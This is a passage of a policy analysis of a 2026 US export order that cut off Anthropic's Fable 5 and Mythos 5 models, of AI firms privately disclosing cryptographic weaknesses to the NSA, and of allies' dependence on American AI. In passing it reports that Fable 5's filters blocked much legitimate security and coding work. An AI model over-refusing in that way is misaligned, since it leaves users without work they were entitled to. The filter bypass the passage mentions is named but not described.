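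Security professionals objected within two days. On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. Kelley (2026) counted more than 30 signatures in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Defense One, June 16), while SC Media counted 126 the same week, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that defenders were racing to fix old flaws and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down the best American models while China was stockpiling flaws.

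The letter also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The complaint has some merit, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little when these two became unavailable. Korman also noted that most defenders could never use Mythos.

Losing Fable 5 hurt programmers more than people testing networks, because the model blocked so much security work that security professionals were joking about its filters on launch day. Mythos 5 was the serious loss for defense, but it affected only Glasswing's members, most of whom had a fallback. The letter is more persuasive as a complaint about the government's method than as a measure of the damage.

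When the order ended, people who use Fable 5 to repair their own software got back a slightly less useful product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The company conceded that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How an export law reached a running model

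The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. New rules normally go through public notice and comment, but the bureau can skip that step by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which is private and imposes a license requirement at once. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead covered all foreigners worldwide.

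The order reached people inside the United States because of a second rule. If a company gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in its San Francisco office, the regulations treat that as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule covers engineers on temporary visas but not permanent residents.

Whether any of this applies to someone who types a question into a hosted model was new and is still contested. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separated three things that the government might be controlling:

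- **The weights.** They are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build attack tools could qualify, while most answers would not.
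- **All use of the model.** The June order went this far. Rozenshtein thought the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers back, which was the very point in dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical that using the model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that being able to access a technology is not a release unless the technology is revealed. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

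Commerce could reply that access does give away part of the technology, because a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. This is a real danger, and Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of doing it. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. With great effort, programmers can work backward from finished software to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not count giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

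Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The text gave critics more grounds to object. In it, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to everyone. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and the House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that come with that power.

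In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent the first letter. The vote suggests that many lawmakers doubted that existing law covered remote use, although Congress sometimes passes laws simply to remove doubt.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Anthropic's models, sued the United States on June 23 and claimed "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued, among other things, that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of such economic importance. The Supreme Court had used that principle in February to strike down the president's emergency tariffs. But Legion dropped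 the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains, so no judge ruled on Commerce's legal theory, and the department could use it again.

### A fast power with a high price

The export letter took effect within one Friday evening, while the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was still being litigated. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot practically keep serving them while it argues with the Commerce Department, because every answer to a foreigner might be a separate violation.

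The government also gained from the cutoff. Anthropic promised officials early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, staff for joint research, and a share of its computing power for government testing. Some of this extended work the company had already been doing for nearly two years. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so on the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had seen a rival lose its two best products overnight, which gave it reason to take the request seriously.

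But the order also hurt the government's own users, as the sequence of release in Lutnick's second letter shows. American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back four days before the government agreed to let the public have the weaker Fable 5. The department could defend that sequence on safety grounds, since it knew who the listed organizations were, but the sequence also restored access for the users whose loss was most awkward for Washington. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had moved "in just two weeks". That is fast for a regulator, but a long wait for a team in the middle of testing a classified network.

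Around June 5, the administration issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told agencies to make sure no company or adversary could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the provision and points out that a week later the government forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments. The order also cut off parts of the NSA. The memorandum covers interruptions by companies and adversaries, but not those ordered by the government itself, as the Commerce Department did by letter.

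### Was the order worth it?

The order lasted less than three weeks, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the damage and suggests that the government could not comfortably keep the restriction in place for long. But nobody knew on June 12 how long the outage would last, so its short duration is less reassuring to an agency planning its defenses. Attackers often need only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, so a gap of weeks could matter. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements, so one cabinet secretary could revise the terms on which access returned.

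Whether the risk justified the order depends partly on the test used to decide when to control a model. Hoefer describes two. The first is whether the model gives an adversary anything that other available models do not. The case for the order looks weak under this test if Anthropic's comparisons are right. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Supporters of this test argue that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, and that waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive had himself written that the government should be able to block unsafe models after testing by an independent third party.

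Even on the stricter view, the order fits Fable 5 much better than Mythos 5, and neither possible reason for it required taking Mythos 5 from the NSA. The Amazon report was about the filters on Fable 5, the public product. Glasswing's members already had a version with fewer filters, so a way around Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new. If the concern was a partner with Chinese links, the government could have had that partner removed.

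Rasser proposes intermediate steps before an emergency order. A narrow problem would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, a serious one to restricted access, and only an acute threat to an emergency order. A new agency, far larger than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with its roughly 30 staff, would check the evidence within 72 hours and publish a written finding within 30 days. Rasser also worries that the June order began with a private report from one company, Amazon, to a cabinet secretary about a competitor, Anthropic. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown, but no independent body had tested its findings in public.

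### After July

The claim that June was a one-off is harder to judge. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models in the same way, and its quarrel with Anthropic was unusually personal. Five Democratic senators who reviewed the administration's actions on August 3 discussed only the Anthropic order and the limits on GPT-5.6. But "is informed" letters are private, so the public might never hear of a narrower one. The R Street Institute argues that any later administration can now use the same tool against any developer it finds inconvenient.

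In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the senators asked for public criteria, a way for companies to rebut the evidence, and a statute. They warned that customers who cannot predict a shutdown will avoid depending on American models, and noted that the share price of a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the June order. One company's share price is weak evidence of what its customers will do, but the incentive to avoid that dependence is clear, and allied governments had already complained.

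An executive order on June 2 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. On September 9, 28 groups asked President Trump to publish the resulting framework, which was still confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized the letter, whose signers ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The groups accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but objected that the largest developers could see rules that smaller developers and Congress could not. A voluntary review would let officials raise a problem before defenders start to rely on a model, which would have helped in June, but it does not limit what officials may do afterward.

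Later, on November 15, Commerce released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting the use of chips that they could not legally buy, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Companies can read this rule and plan for it, which nobody could do with Lutnick's letter. The rule covers the machines that run models but leaves open whether a foreigner who uses an American model has received an export.

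## What follows when companies learn of a weakness before the government does?

The June order stopped Anthropic from supplying a model, but officials cannot use an export letter to find out what a company has already discovered with a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption in everyday use. Each then chose when to tell the US government, which gave it leverage unrelated to supplying a service.

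### What a company gains by knowing first

A company that learns of a weakness before the government does can withhold the secret only until it tells someone, whereas a supplier can threaten to withhold a service repeatedly. The company would also find the secret hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing. A company that offered to sell the NSA information about a weakness in a widely used code would have to reveal much of that information to be believed, and the offer would look like blackmail.

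The leverage comes mostly from timing. The company decides when officials hear and who else does. Delay matters especially in encryption, because a spy can record scrambled messages today and read them years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple comparison, which gives

years exposed = years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch − years until an attack works

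Suppose an embassy's cables must stay secret for 15 years, the foreign ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, and an attack on the old encryption will become practical in 12 years. The last cables sent under the old system will be exposed for 15 + 4 − 12 = 7 years. If a company keeps its discovery of the weakness to itself for a year before the ministry starts work, they will be exposed for eight years, even if the company threatens no one.

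### The December disclosures

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, the oldest method in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number into primes, and elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on other mathematical problems.

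On December 2, the NSA (2026) told owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these replacements. It said frontier developers had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a calmer joint statement, saying the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither document named an algorithm. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a mathematical cryptographer called such an NSA warning "quite rare".

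The difference in tone partly reflects the audience. Classified networks carry secrets that an adversary would bother to record now, and the NSA pointed out that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, so owners may have to replace them. The agency was also running out of time on its own schedule, with a deadline in its program for new algorithms falling on January 1 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The guidance called for operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

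Outsiders used that guidance to guess at the secret, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the methods on the NSA's list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that ordinary computers could run. The security technologist Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Foreign intelligence services can read the same list, so withholding the algorithm's name probably hid less from them than from hospitals and banks.

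The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. If somebody cut that to 2¹⁰⁰, about 270 million times fewer, cryptographers would call the curve broken, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish the attack. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Nobody has published the size of the real improvement, but a discovery can be alarming before it makes an attack practical, and later improvements can make the attack practical.

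On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. Both companies moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

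Without dates, outsiders cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the discovery prompted that request, the government knew by about the middle of October, some seven weeks before the public warning. The government may have alerted the owners of classified networks privately. Any agency it did not alert may have spent those weeks buying equipment it will have to replace.

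| Who | What they knew | Known by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how they found them | Undisclosed |
| US government | What the companies reported | Probably October |
| Britain's NCSC and the internet company Cloudflare | What their briefings contained | December 3 at the latest |
| Everyone else | That some cryptography is weaker than it seemed | December 2 |

### Nothing obliged the companies to report

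No general American law seems to have required the two companies to tell anyone. The reporting rules that Congress ordered after SolarWinds cover incidents, and discovering a mathematical shortcut is not an incident. The promises that Anthropic made to get its models back in June covered ways around its own safeguards. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to start in September 2026, apply to manufacturers when attackers are exploiting flaws in their own products.

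Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and has barred people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Chinese officials are therefore legally entitled to much of the information that two companies chose to give American officials in 2026.

The usual custom of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker also works poorly here. A mathematical method has no single maker and can't be patched. Millions of systems have to switch to another method, which takes years, so an embargo that lasts until everyone is safe would never end. NIST is the closest thing to a maker because it owns the civilian standards. Soghoian complained that it posted only one short statement, late on December 3. In it, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods and expressed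 confidence in the new ones. It based that confidence on its assessment of research that Anthropic had reported, apparently the company's published papers on the mathematics behind the new standards. The companies say those papers have nothing to do with the secret weaknesses.

The companies could probably have published what they found. American officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and export rules generally don't cover published research. In the 1990s, when the government was trying to restrict the spread of strong encryption, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own program. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

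Selling the weakness would have been harder. The export rules cover technology for defeating encryption, so a private sale to a foreign buyer would probably have needed a license. A sale to an American agency would not have needed one, and brokers already sell software flaws to governments. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 warning, so anyone with even a day's notice could have made money by betting against it.

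Self-interest discouraged Anthropic and OpenAI from publishing an attack. Both protect their customers' data with the affected cryptography, so publication would have put those customers at risk. They had also seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could take a product off the market. Another company might not have these reasons for restraint. A firm that made post-quantum security products, for example, would have gained from a panic.

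### How the government decides about flaws it finds itself

An American agency that finds a flaw must choose whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in spying or law enforcement. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency submits any flaw that is new and not publicly known to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members within one business day. They have five business days to accept or dispute the agency's recommendation. If they cannot agree, a board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, discusses the flaw and can vote. A member that still objects can take the matter to the National Security Council. When the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days.

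The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and what would happen to companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge came out. The charter favors disclosure, but agreements with outside partners can exempt a flaw from the normal process. Outsiders cannot easily tell how this preference works in practice, because the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 without saying how many it kept. Soghoian considers the balance "tilted".

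Under a special rule in the charter, anyone in government who finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function must report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the process. Officials have not said whether the companies' discoveries went through that process. If they did, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had a say in how long the public would wait to learn of them. If they did not, the decision may have rested largely with the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and might have a use for the weaknesses.

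The process also binds only the government. If its board had voted for secrecy, Anthropic and OpenAI could still have published. But they agreed to "close consultation", which has no public timetable, board or route of appeal. Cryptographers whom officials brief are under similar constraints. According to Soghoian, people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Although the companies knew of the weakness first, officials had considerable influence within weeks over who else could learn of it.

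In an older case, IBM kept a code-breaking method secret at the NSA's urging. IBM researchers discovered the powerful technique, now known as differential cryptanalysis, while designing the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, and they strengthened their design against it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries if IBM had published the technique. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it around 1990 and used it to break other ciphers, including one from the Japanese telephone company NTT. During the 15 years or so that the technique stayed secret, American users of the standard were safe from it, while designers elsewhere built ciphers that it could defeat.

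### The June 2 executive order

President Trump's executive order of June 2 tried to give the government earlier notice without a licensing law. It provided for voluntary reviews in the 30 days before a model's release. The government can test the model's cyber skills in classified settings, using targets and methods that it would not show the company. A developer that refuses to take part may still release its model. The order also called for a clearinghouse to collect and pass on reports of vulnerabilities.

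The officials' framework for the tests was still confidential in September. In June the president signed a separate order, number 14412, to speed up the federal move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the advice on December 2, the day it came out, which showed that the government had coordinated with industry. It is less clear how the clearinghouse has fared, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that they had reported to "the US government" and did not say whether their findings went through it.

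Even if well run, these arrangements would have added little in this case. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and a 30-day window before release may open long after such a discovery. Classified testers could learn that a model is good at breaking codes, but finding a particular weakness can take far more computing time than a short evaluation allows. A clearinghouse is better suited to software flaws, which can be patched, than to mathematical flaws.

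The NSA is now considering stronger rules. According to Reuters, it has sent the companies a proposal under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. Developers would also have to limit what commercial users can discover. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would let officials decide who may do the research, though they would not be licenses to release models, which the June order declined to create.

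The first look also has a precedent. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented on grounds of academic freedom. The 2026 proposal would be harsher on foreigners. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

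### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Relying on companies to report weaknesses appears to have worked so far. Two competing companies found weaknesses they could have published, and both went to the government. No working attack has appeared in public. Large companies, including Google and Mozilla, have started moving faster to replacement encryption that already existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the two companies confirmed their findings.

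That record includes only reported discoveries, so nobody can say whether another developer has found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. Two laboratories found them separately within months, which suggests that a third could. The separate discoveries also make a secret less valuable as leverage, since neither company could be sure that the other would stay silent.

The NSA has a better case for controlling the research than its critics allow. China cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) relayed an Axios report that such theft was a major concern. The developers had told officials that their models were advancing on the relevant mathematics far faster than expected. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, while improving an attack may take months, so a pause could give defenders time.

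How much time the pause gains depends on what foreign developers do during it. Some estimates cited by Reuters put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly 60 days. AISI's estimate for open-weight models is longer, at four to seven months, but the pause would outlast that too if it ran through the spring. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to publicly disagreeing with the NSA when they made a milder version of this point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

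The strongest objection to the arrangement is that it ran through one government. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could then confirm that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Other governments use the same cryptography, and those that were not briefed had to plan from a press release and a list of methods to remove. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, could tell them to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, but he could not tell them why. His posts appear in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

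A company might have told NIST, or several allied agencies, at the same time as the NSA. Telling more agencies raises the risk of a leak, and leaking a real attack would be worse than leaking an ordinary software flaw because nobody could patch it in a week. But a rule requiring companies to tell the NSA first would take that choice away from them. Britain, like everyone else, would hear only when the NSA decided to tell it.

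## What is the position of states that host no leading AI company?

Most states are worse placed than Britain, which at least had the NSA to brief it on the cryptographic weaknesses. They host no frontier developer, so they depend on a foreign company for the model and on that company's host state for permission to keep using it. A dispute with either, or between the two, can end the service.

### Two ways to lose a model

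Woodward and Rogoyski argue that hosting no leading AI company is a national security problem for a state. They reason that frontier models are becoming useful for cyber defense, but the host state can withdraw them within days and without notice, and customers' contracts usually give them no remedy. Attackers would lose little, because they can run open-weight models or use ordinary commercial accounts, where a rule based on nationality is hard to enforce. A state could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers still have nearly equivalent ones. It also could not easily build its own. By one count they cite, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models.

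The first step is the weakest, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings, so the danger is mostly in the future. The second step rests on only one episode, though a clear one. Companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers, because the order applied to the developer regardless of who resold its models.

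The second dependence is harder to guard against, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each company has a 5 percent chance of stopping its service in a given year for its own reasons, and each host state has a 10 percent chance of ordering all its companies to stop. Assume these events are independent and each stoppage lasts the whole year.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every model |
|---|---|
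| One American supplier | 14.5 percent |
| Two American suppliers | 10.2 percent |
| One American supplier and one from another host state | 2.1 percent |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A contract with a second American company removes most of the company risk but none of the host-state risk. China is the only other host state, and few Western governments would let a Chinese company run a security service for them.

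### Weaponized interdependence

Woodward and Rogoyski take their central idea from a political science paper, *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). The paper argues that a few members of an economic network become hubs with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers tend to join where many others already are and operators save money by routing traffic through central points. Businesses build these hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through or to cut others off. The paper calls the first use the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe everyone, and the second the chokepoint effect.

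A state can exploit its authority over a hub only if it has domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. One of the article's two cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. The United States and its European allies, acting together, could obtain SWIFT's records and cut off a country's banks. In the other case, the internet, American agencies could make technology companies hand over foreigners' data, but no American institution could order those companies to cut off another country.

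The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 partly filled that gap, although no court has ruled on whether export law covers hosted models. American agencies need no new law to monitor foreign users, because they can already compel a company that hosts a model in the United States to produce foreigners' data, which could include code that a foreign ministry has sent to the model. There is no public evidence that they have done so with a frontier developer's records, but a cautious ministry would plan for the possibility.

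Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as a chokepoint closing, but note that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud machines behind them, whereas Farrell and Newman wrote about networks. This difference matters more than they acknowledge. A bank cannot leave SWIFT on its own, since a payment message is useless unless the other bank receives it, but an agency can move its code scans to another model without persuading anyone else to switch. Foreign customers stay with Anthropic or OpenAI because their models are better and rivals are expensive to build, so they become less dependent whenever a rival comes close. Farrell and Newman recognized this kind of limit in the oil market, which has too many sellers for any state to control them all. They also thought the United States was most likely to lose its hubs if its own allies left, because allies have the means to set up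 alternatives.

### What allies said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Ireland on June 14, on his way to the G7 summit in France, that nobody had done anything wrong in the cutoff, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to learn from it and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added. Ten days earlier, he had already launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that treats reliance on foreign cloud providers as a weakness, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

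On June 17, after a G7 lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*). He warned that American firms could lose value if customers could suddenly lose access to their products. He wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate directly, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

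The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, cited as a precedent in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) the case of a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. It also cited Adobe's move to cut off Venezuela in 2019, a weaker example because Adobe obtained a US license before its deadline and kept serving Venezuelan customers. Both cases involved sanctions on chosen targets, while the June order covered every ally at once.

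NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the United States lifted the order. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that President Trump would arrive with unusual leverage, because Washington decides which allies may use the models most capable at cyber work. She expected the official program to barely mention the subject. NATO acts by consensus, which includes the United States, so a formal complaint was unlikely. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, expressed the concern neutrally, saying that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt.

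### What allies have obtained

At first only a few countries, including Britain, could run tests on Mythos, while European Union institutions openly demanded access, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic's June expansion brought in organizations from more than 15 countries, but access was still not guaranteed. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply and advanced manufacturing, which India joined in February, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Their membership did not exempt them from the June order.

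Access to ordinary products has been more even since then. Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new models to about twenty partners. The limits lasted 12 days, and British organizations then got the models on the same day as everyone else (Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*). OpenAI said this kind of government vetting should not become "the long-term default". Access to the most permissive cyber models is less even, since a Japanese or Indian power company that wants Anthropic's top tier must pass a joint review with the US government.

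An abandoned American rule would have treated allies less equally but given them more notice of where they stood. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, got preferential treatment. India and several EU members, such as Poland, fell into a middle group with caps on the computing power they could import, and they resented the ranking. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

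Some states have made concessions for closer ties with the United States. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski expect more bargains of this kind, since Washington can restore access selectively. In August they still listed published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies as things dependent states should seek.

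### The British case

Britain has nearly everything it needs for AI-enabled cyber defense except a leading AI developer of its own. Its signals intelligence agency is among the strongest in the world, the NCSC has long experience defending civilian networks, and the AI Security Institute tests leading models, some before release. The AI laboratory DeepMind began in London, but Google's parent company owns it, and the lab's most capable models are American products.

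The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in the year after January 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the target is measured from that starting point, it is about 40 exaFLOPS, and Britain got halfway there in a year. The government also plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is buying the capacity to run and test models, and its official plans do not promise a rival to the American ones.

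Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. The French AI and Digital Council drew the same distinction between hosting and control for France. Domestic data centers might help in talks with Washington, but they would not stop an American company from obeying an order to switch off its service.

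In early July, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to "count even on its allies" for technology, as quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. The committee also asked ministers for an overall plan, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). In June, one MP, Al Carns, had complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. They had been able to use it for only three days, so the immediate damage must have been small.

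In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, had asked the department responsible for business and science to assess how losing frontier models would harm the country's economy and security. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which relayed the report, described the request as urgent and expected an answer within weeks. The request suggests that the Cabinet Office had no such estimate when the June order arrived.

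Any such estimate has to combine three quantities:

cost = days of cutoff × daily loss with no substitute × share of the loss that substitutes cannot cover

Suppose that losing every American frontier model would cost Britain £100 million a day if nothing replaced them. If open-weight models and older software made up for 70 percent of that loss, an 18-day cutoff would cost 18 × £100 million × 0.3 = £540 million. If the order covered only one company and its rivals made up for 95 percent, the cost would be £90 million. The events of June resembled the second case, so they are weak evidence of what the first would cost. The security loss is harder to price, because an undiscovered flaw costs nothing until an attacker uses it.

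### GPS and Galileo

Europe has faced a similar choice before. The United States built the satellite navigation system GPS for its armed forces and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to lead Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite assurances from the United States, an ally.

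European governments approved development of the Galileo satellite navigation system in 2002, over American objections, partly because they feared losing access to GPS. Galileo also promised contracts for European industry and a system under civilian control. The United States had never switched GPS off for them, but with AI they have seen an actual cutoff, so their reason to build their own AI is stronger.

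Building a frontier AI model is also harder than building a satellite navigation system. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, 14 years after the decision to develop it, and the delay was tolerable because satellite positioning was still much the same service as in 2002. A frontier model designed at the start of a 14-year program would be obsolete before the program was a quarter finished. The 2004 agreement between the United States and Europe may be more instructive. The United States accepted Galileo, and Europe changed its planned signal so that American forces could jam it locally without disrupting their own. Paying for an alternative gave Europe a place in the negotiations, but the agreement still protected American military needs.

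### What these states can bargain with

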